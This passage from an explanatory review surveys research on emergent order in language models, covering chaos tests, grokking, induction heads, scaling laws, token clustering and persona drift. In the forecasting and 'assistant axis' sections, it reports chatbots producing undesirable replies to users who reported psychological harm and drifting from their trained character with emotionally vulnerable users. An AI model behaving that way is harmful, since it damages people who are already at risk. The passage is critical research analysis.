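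The result is therefore not evidence of criticality. It also covers only one architecture at one size, and its order parameter gives no information about the ordinary transformers used in today's chatbots.

### Small disturbances and the first different word

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. They made tiny random changes to the vectors of a prompt and let the model continue with greedy decoding, so that random sampling couldn't make the runs diverge.

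In about 90 percent of pairs, the two runs wrote exactly the same words for a while. The distance between their hidden states sometimes even shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly moved apart. The researchers tried to estimate the Lyapunov exponent, λ, which describes the growth of a small difference d₀ in a chaotic system:

d(t) = d₀ × exp(λt)

The jumps fitted this formula poorly, and they report that they could not obtain a robust value.

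Greedy decoding can produce such jumps without chaos. If two tokens have scores of 5.0001 and 5.0000, lowering the first score by 0.0002 changes the choice, so the text continues from a different word. A word-pair table would do the same wherever two counts were nearly tied. Rounding can also change which token is chosen. The network's 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart in the range where most of its activations lie, and the deliberate changes had a total size of only 0.00025 to 0.0005.

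The experiment shows that the model is sensitive to small changes, but it doesn't demonstrate chaos. Its most useful test limited how many earlier tokens attention could reach. With a medium-sized window, the runs never separated, because they produced enough identical text to push the altered prompt out of the window before any token differed. Attention therefore carries the disturbance forward. Similarly, Jaca and colleagues found that the late layers' trajectories had patterns like those of known chaotic systems, but separating the model's dynamics from the structure of language would require a control that fed human text through the same layers.

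### A brain measure applied to GPT-2

Other physics-style measures are meant to distinguish kinds of activity. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) borrowed two such measures from brain research. One measures how long fluctuations persist and scores highest at values typical of a waking brain. The other measures how much the synchrony among 128 channels of activity varies over time. They combined the two into an index and applied it to GPT-2-medium, a model with 345 million parameters, in 15 runs under each of five conditions.

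| Condition | Average index |
|---|---|
| Prompts that call for reasoning | 0.41 |
| The same prompts, with noise added to the weights | 0.19 |
| The same prompts, with attention heads removed | 0.17 |
| The same prompts, at temperature 2.5 | −0.19 |
| Requests to repeat a word or phrase | −0.58 |

Among the comparisons with intact reasoning, only the one with high temperature remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The reported figures are also inconsistent, because the averages and standard errors put reasoning and repetition about eight standard errors apart, while the test statistic is 2.48.

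A change in the text itself could explain the difference in the index, without any separate regime of reasoning. Temperature 2.5 makes the words far less predictable, and the hidden states reflect those words. Ugail and Howard recommend controls that match the entropy of the output. They also describe overlapping results and continuous variation instead of distinct states, so the study doesn't establish a transition between regimes.

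### Swapping states between true and false answers

A model can answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used this variation to test whether false answers behave like an attractor. He had the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 continue each of 61 prompts 20 times. For 27 prompts, at least two continuations were correct and at least two were false. For example, after "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", the model sometimes wrote "Naypyidaw", which is correct, and sometimes "Yangon".

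Akarlar then took the hidden state at one layer of one run, just after the first generated token, and put it into a run with the opposite answer. Akarlar ran 24 trials per layer, three on each of eight prompts.

| Swap | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| False state into a correct run, making the answer false | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Correct state into a false run, making the answer correct | 33.3% | 16.0% |

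He concludes that false answers have a deep basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. He compares the correction and corruption rates with the same baseline, 10.4 percent, which is how often the model answered correctly when he sampled the prompts again. That baseline is suitable for correction, but corruption should be compared with the rate of false answers.

Across all 27 prompts, 55 percent of the original continuations were false. The rate may have been much higher on the eight prompts in the experiment, because only about a tenth of the new samples were correct. If a swap merely disrupted the run, the model would in effect answer afresh. If it then gave false answers 80 percent of the time and correct ones 10 percent, corruption would appear to succeed eight times as often as correction, even without a basin. The controls all started from false runs. Replacing the state of a correct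 run with one from another correct run would show how much the swap itself disrupts a correct run.

The correction rate is uncertain too. It is the highest rate among the 28 layers tested, with no adjustment for testing so many. The same single swap at layer 20 corrected 20.8, 29.2 and 12.5 percent of false runs in three parts of the study. This variation is nearly as large as the rise from 12.5 to 33.3 percent that Akarlar found when he repeated the swap over four tokens. He takes that rise as evidence that escape requires sustained intervention.

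A simple probe of the prompt's hidden state could also predict how often a model would answer falsely, with a correlation of 0.78. But the correlation was slightly negative within the categories of invented facts and false premises, because the probe had mostly learned to recognize the type of question. The swaps show that hidden states influence the answer, but the asymmetry doesn't yet pass the base-rate test.

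### Forecasting a change in behaviour

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) offers a formula for forecasting a model's behaviour, which is a harder test than describing it afterwards. The formula is inspired by the way groups of animals merge and split. Johnson and Huo average a model's hidden states over the conversation so far to get a vector C. They do the same for six acceptable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", to get B, and for six unacceptable ones to get D.

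If C·D is larger than C·B, the formula predicts unacceptable text immediately. If not, and if B·D is larger than B·B, it predicts a shift after about

n* = [C·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

sentences or phrases. For instance, if C·B = 1, C·D = 0.6, B·B = 1 and B·D = 1.1, the fraction is −0.4 / −0.1 = 4 and the exponential is 1, so the shift should come after about four phrases. If B·D is smaller than B·B, acceptable text is stable and no shift should occur.

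The researchers tested this on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters and three loaded questions, such as "Are vaccines dangerous?" In 19 of 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether unacceptable text would appear immediately or later. They compare this with 50 percent accuracy for guessing, but if most cases fell into one category, always choosing that category would do better than 50 percent. The 21 cases also aren't independent, because they come from only three questions and several closely related models. And the calculation uses the first generated token, which already contains some of the answer. The result is promising, but the researchers tested only whether the formula predicts the right category, not whether it predicts the right number of phrases.

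Their other forecast, posted in April 2025, concerns long conversations. In March 2026, Stanford researchers released chats from people who reported psychological harm, and Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 of these people. An undesirable reply was more likely when more of the earlier conversation had been undesirable (odds ratio 4.73) and when the user's last message had been undesirable (odds ratio 2.70). The length of the conversation made no clear difference.

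Because the forecast came first, the researchers could not have fitted it to these data. But a much simpler process would produce the same pattern. Suppose that 10 percent of replies are undesirable in half of the conversations and 60 percent in the other half, and that within each conversation the rate stays constant and every reply is independent of the last. If six of the first ten replies are undesirable, the conversation almost certainly belongs to the 60 percent group, so its history predicts the next reply better than a single message does.

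Another check does rule out this process. When the researchers shuffled the labels within each conversation, keeping its overall share of undesirable replies, the replies no longer clustered. The correlation between one reply's label and the next was 0.09 in the real order and −0.07 after shuffling. The user may cause the clustering by staying on a subject for a while. The analysis also used labels for the messages, not the hidden-state vectors in the formula. Testing the formula itself would require calculating n* before each reply and showing that it predicts the next shift better than the recent labels alone.

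## Whether the order comes from the model, its training or the loop around it

The clearest examples of order that nobody designed come from training, before a model has held any conversation. Researchers have watched small networks develop their own methods of calculation and then reconstructed those methods from the weights.

### Adding on a clock

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, as hours do on a clock. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, the network was trained on half of a division table. It learned that half almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps, but did little better than chance on the other half until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to master that half.

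For the formula x³ + xy² + y, the networks found no order and only memorized their examples, even when those examples made up 95 percent of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Theirs added numbers modulo 113 and trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 o'clock is at 270° and five hours are 150°, which makes 420°, the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does this on five circles at once, with the numbers going round each circle a different number of times. If the circles count equally, the score of a candidate answer c to a + b is

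Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

The right answer makes every cosine 1, for a total of 5. An answer off by one gets 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2. A single circle with k = 1 would hardly separate the two, since the right answer would score 1 and the wrong one 0.998.

This formula accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The result comes close to the standard set by Krakauer and colleagues, because a few variables inside the network predict its answers without referring to individual weights.

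The sudden improvement also had a gradual cause. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized its examples. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it slowly came to rely on the circles, although its accuracy on new sums stayed low. It then lost its memorized answers, and its accuracy on new sums jumped.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the takeover to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking all the weights and so favours solutions with small ones. Their networks showed no delayed generalization without it or a similar pressure. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their best-known run, so it may only speed the process up. The delay also depends on scarce data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 20 percent of an addition table because the delay disappears with larger shares.

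The finished circuit depends on the task, the starting weights and the training settings. The circle comes from the task, because remainders wrap around. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network adopts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits, known as the "clock" and the "pizza", for the same task.

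Whether this is self-organization depends on which part of the result the word refers to. Gradient descent adjusts each weight individually, but each adjustment depends on the current values of all the other weights. The training rule doesn't specify circles or assign frequencies to neurons. The neurons' division of labour therefore arises from their interaction, while the goal of getting the sums right comes from the data and the loss.

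### A circuit for repetition

A similar change happens in language models. An attention head is one of several units in each layer that pass information between tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. If "leys" followed "Durs" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "leys" more likely the next time "Durs" appears.

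In model after model, these heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which is 1 or 2 percent of the way through for large models. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text. Before the change, the loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 lower than on the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 lower, so the correct token typically got about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Some predictions got worse, though. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley", and after the change the models gave "Potter" a lower probability when "Mrs Potter" first appeared.

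No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the jump, and some small models trained on a different dataset made the same jump. Models with only one layer never did, because the circuit needs two heads in successive layers. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that a single head could also use the previous token. With this change, one-layer models made the jump and deeper ones made it sooner. The architecture therefore determines whether and when the circuit forms, while the repetition in ordinary text makes it useful. In small models, removing the heads sharply reduced the use of earlier text. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the heads form at the same time as the models get better at using earlier text.

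Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long. They also proved that the weights move within only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these accounted for the head's emergence. These results are for a modified transformer trained on a minimal task.

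Larger models also go through recognizable stages. Melody Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), followed open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The hidden states first collapsed into few dimensions, then spread into many more while the models' memorization of short word sequences peaked, and finally became more compact as performance on other tasks improved. The stages came in the same order in two families of models, which suggests that this kind of training regularly produces them, but correlations between geometry and performance do not show that one causes the other.

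Induction heads are weaker evidence against the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis than they may seem. They work for any pair of tokens, which a fixed n-gram table cannot do, but a table that also counted the words in the current context would make similar predictions. Induction heads are also a plausible cause of repetition in finished models.

### The falling loss

The best-attested regularity in language models concerns how well they predict text. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes it as a predictable fall in training loss, following a power law, as developers increase model size, data and computation. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used version in 2022:

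L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 stands for the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Doubling N cuts the second term by 21 percent, and doubling D cuts the third by 18 percent.

The formula usefully predicted how well a model would do before it was trained. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.99. The same amount of computation could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, with a lower predicted loss of 1.94. DeepMind trained that model, called Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher despite being a quarter of the size.

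A power law of this shape does not require a neural network, however. Suppose that a program estimates how often a fair coin lands heads by counting n tosses. Its expected loss on the next toss is about

0.693 + 1 / (2n)

The first term is the coin's unpredictability, and the second halves whenever the number of tosses doubles. So even a program that only counts can have a loss that falls toward a floor as a power law. Chinchilla's success supports the formula as a law of training, but not the idea that the model has gone beyond statistics.

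Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* offers an explanation for part of the scaling law in transformers. A model has to represent many more features than its vectors have entries, so the features interfere with one another, which adds a loss inversely proportional to the width of the vectors. If this account is right, that part of the law comes from the geometry of packing many features into a limited space.

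### Seven times faster since early 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that was kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave the correct next token therefore rose at a rate of about 2 percent a year in the first period and 17 percent a year in the second.

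From the scaling law alone, one would expect the opposite. With Hoffmann's exponents and the best balance of model size and training data, ten times the computation shrinks the gap between the loss and its floor by about 30 percent. If computation grows tenfold every year, a gap of 1 becomes 0.70, then 0.49, then 0.35, so the improvement gets smaller each year.

The record does not refute the law, because its horizontal axis shows dates rather than computation. Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that he would still like to see the same plot against computation. If the law is unchanged, a fall seven times as steep would require the logarithm of computation to grow at least seven times as fast, for example with computation growing by a factor of 128 every year instead of 2.

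A change in the training recipe is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research while also making its training runs larger. The user doesn't claim certainty but considers this the null hypothesis to beat. The measurement could also explain part of the acceleration. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports concerns about the small test sample and a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, though it says the acceleration is probably not an artefact. Because the sample consists of code, adding more code to the training mix could also lower the loss on it without a similar gain elsewhere.

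These explanations are hard to separate without knowing how much computation and which training recipe each model used. The regularity that a scaling law describes does not belong to the model alone, because its numbers depend on the recipe. The constants in Hoffmann's formula hold for one architecture, data mix and training method, and engineers keep changing all three. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the laws carry over between recipes because their measure of computation leaves out how efficiently a system realizes it. But the slope may change too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of a hypothetical design that has the same effect as 1.1 times as much computation in a small training run and 4 times as much in one 100,000 times larger.

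Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a chatbot capable. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that follows. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open reasoning models with the same pretraining loss became more capable over time, at about half the rate of the best open models (52 percent, 95 percent interval 35 to 75).

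### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

A model's loss can fall smoothly while particular skills improve abruptly, and researchers disagree about how many of those abrupt gains are real. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute many of them to the scoring. They found that more than 92 percent of the supposedly sudden abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing similar rules.

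Induction heads show that scoring can't explain every abrupt change. When they form, they produce a visible bump in the loss, which is a continuous measure averaged over many thousands of tokens. But that bump occurs during the training of one model, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Du, Zeng and colleagues studied a question closer to theirs, and reported in 2024 that performance on some tests stays at chance until a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain value, and then improves, even with continuous scoring.

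Krakauer and colleagues describe another proposal, that the new abilities of larger models come from a predictable improvement in using examples in the prompt, together with instruction tuning. They also reject a popular sign of emergence called double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. Fitting a simple curve to a set of points can produce the same pattern. They find it more persuasive that, in networks trained on a given task, the peak in error coincided with a change in how the weights encoded features.

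Grokking suggests how both sides can be right, because accuracy jumped while the circular structure inside the network grew steadily. To predict the jump, a researcher would need to know which internal quantity to track. Nanda and colleagues could identify it only after analyzing the finished network, and they had no theory of when the jump would come. Researchers still mostly can't do this for large models. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on OpenAI's record, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

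### Tokens that gather as they pass through the layers

Once training ends and the weights are frozen, any further self-organization has to come from interactions during use. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues studied one such interaction in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (2023). They treat each token's vector as a particle on the surface of a sphere, and depth in the network as time. In the simplest case, every particle moves toward a weighted average of all the particles:

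dx_i/dt = P_i( Σ_j w_ij x_j ), where w_ij is proportional to exp(β x_i · x_j)

The weights w_ij add up to 1 for each token, P_i keeps the particle on the sphere, and β determines how much extra weight similar tokens get. Geshkovski and colleagues, and mathematicians who built on their work, proved that in three or more dimensions the particles all end at the same point from almost every starting arrangement.

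With two tokens and β = 0, the angle φ between them follows

dφ/dt = −sin φ

Two particles that start 90° apart are about 40° apart at time 1, 15° at time 2 and 6° at time 3. On a circle, the case β = 0 is the Kuramoto model, the standard mathematical description of how oscillators such as Huygens's clocks fall into step. This result fits the definition of self-organization better than any other result about language models, because the order comes entirely from the particles' influence on one another.

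It depends on strong assumptions, though. All layers have the same weights, each token attends to all the others, and the network has no feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. In the simple case, each token passes on its own vector unchanged. If it passed on the reverse of its vector, the two tokens would move apart to opposite sides of the circle. Trained weights therefore determine whether tokens gather.

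Geshkovski and colleagues found a similar tendency in ALBERT, a Google model that reuses the same weights in every layer. When it processed a paragraph from Wikipedia, the token vectors became more alike over its 24 layers, and more alike still when the researchers ran 48. ALBERT was a favourable choice because its shared weights meet one of their main assumptions. Today's chatbots have different weights in each layer and do not let tokens attend to later ones. They would also be useless if all their token vectors became identical, because they would make the same prediction everywhere in the text. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas showed in 2021 that attention alone quickly makes the vectors alike, and that feed-forward blocks and the connections that carry each vector past a layer counteract this.

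The theorem concerns the limit of infinite depth, but a real model has at most about 100 layers. When β is large, the particles can remain in several separate groups for a very long time before they merge, so these temporary groups are probably more relevant to real models than the single point they eventually reach.

### Where a chatbot's habits come from

Clustering happens within a single pass through the network, so it doesn't explain why a conversation between two copies of a chatbot turns to the topic of consciousness. Such tendencies could come from pretraining, later stages of training, or the loop around the model.

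Christina Lu and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), looked for a chatbot's character in the hidden states of several open models. They recorded these states while the models played many roles, then found the direction along which the roles differed most. The helpful assistant that developers train a model to be was at one end. Pushing the hidden states away from that end made the models more willing to identify as something else, and a strong push often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

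Lu and colleagues also compared these models with base models, which had only gone through pretraining. The base models already had the direction, and in them it favoured helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches and suppressed spiritual ones. Pretraining therefore seems to supply the range of characters, and later training seems to move the model to one region of it. They think later training holds the model there only loosely. Models drifted away from the assistant character in conversations about their own nature and in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users. Limiting how far the hidden states could move along the direction reduced the drift.

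This suggests that spiritual bliss in Claude Opus 4 may occur because two copies discussing their own existence drift away from the trained character and into a style already available from pretraining. A different explanation is that training gave Claude the character of a hippie. Lu and colleagues did not test Opus 4, so the drift explanation is only a hypothesis. A researcher could test it on an open model by recording the model's position along the direction at every turn. If the trained character is responsible for how a conversation ends, the model should stay near the assistant end of the direction throughout.

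Ko and Geiping cite related evidence that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. They also describe an essay in which the blogger Nostalgebraist argues that developers never fully specified the assistant's character, so models fill the gaps with patterns from both pretraining and later training.

Later training can also make recurring endings more likely in any loop, simply by narrowing the range of phrasings a model uses. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's outputs less varied than training on example answers did.

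### Three comparisons that would separate the sources

To find out whether a conversational habit comes from the model, the loop or the training data, a researcher has to change them one at a time.

| Comparison | What a change in the ending would show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Same loop, different models | Something about the models matters | Ko and Geiping's debates end in regions that differ by model |
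| Same model, different loops | The loop matters | Kaplanski's results depend heavily on the update rule and memory |
| Same architecture, different training data | The training data matter | Olsson and colleagues saw the same jump on a second dataset, but they did not study conversations |

The first comparison can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training, because commercial models differ in both. Comparisons between successive versions of Claude have the same problem. The third comparison would be the most informative, but it has the least evidence about conversations.

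A suitable experiment would start from one open base model and train two chatbots from it. Both would learn from the same example conversations, except that one set would leave out every discussion of consciousness and the model's own nature and replace it with an equal amount of other text. The researcher would then run both chatbots in two loops, one that keeps the full history and one that keeps only the last message. In an invented set of results, these are the shares of conversations that end on consciousness:

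| Training conversations | Full history | Last message only |
|---|---|---|
| With discussions of consciousness | 80% | 20% |
| Without them | 15% | 15% |

Here the ending depends on both the training data and the loop, because changing either one makes it much less common. Its frequency therefore can't be divided into a percentage from each. If the top row were instead 80 and 75 percent, the training data would explain nearly all of the difference. With 100 conversations in each cell, the standard error of the difference between 80 and 15 percent is about 5 percentage points, so chance could not plausibly explain that difference.

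100 conversations with one chatbot are evidence about only one training run, so the researcher would have to repeat the training several times with different random seeds. In modular addition, the seed alone determines which frequencies a network uses, and it might also determine which of several endings a chatbot reaches most often. The researcher should also run the base model through the same loops, with its prompt laid out as a transcript so that it continues the conversation. If its conversations also end on consciousness, the later training did not create the habit. To find out whether the pretraining text did, the researcher would have to train models from scratch on different texts, which is expensive for large models but feasible at the size of the smaller Pythia models.
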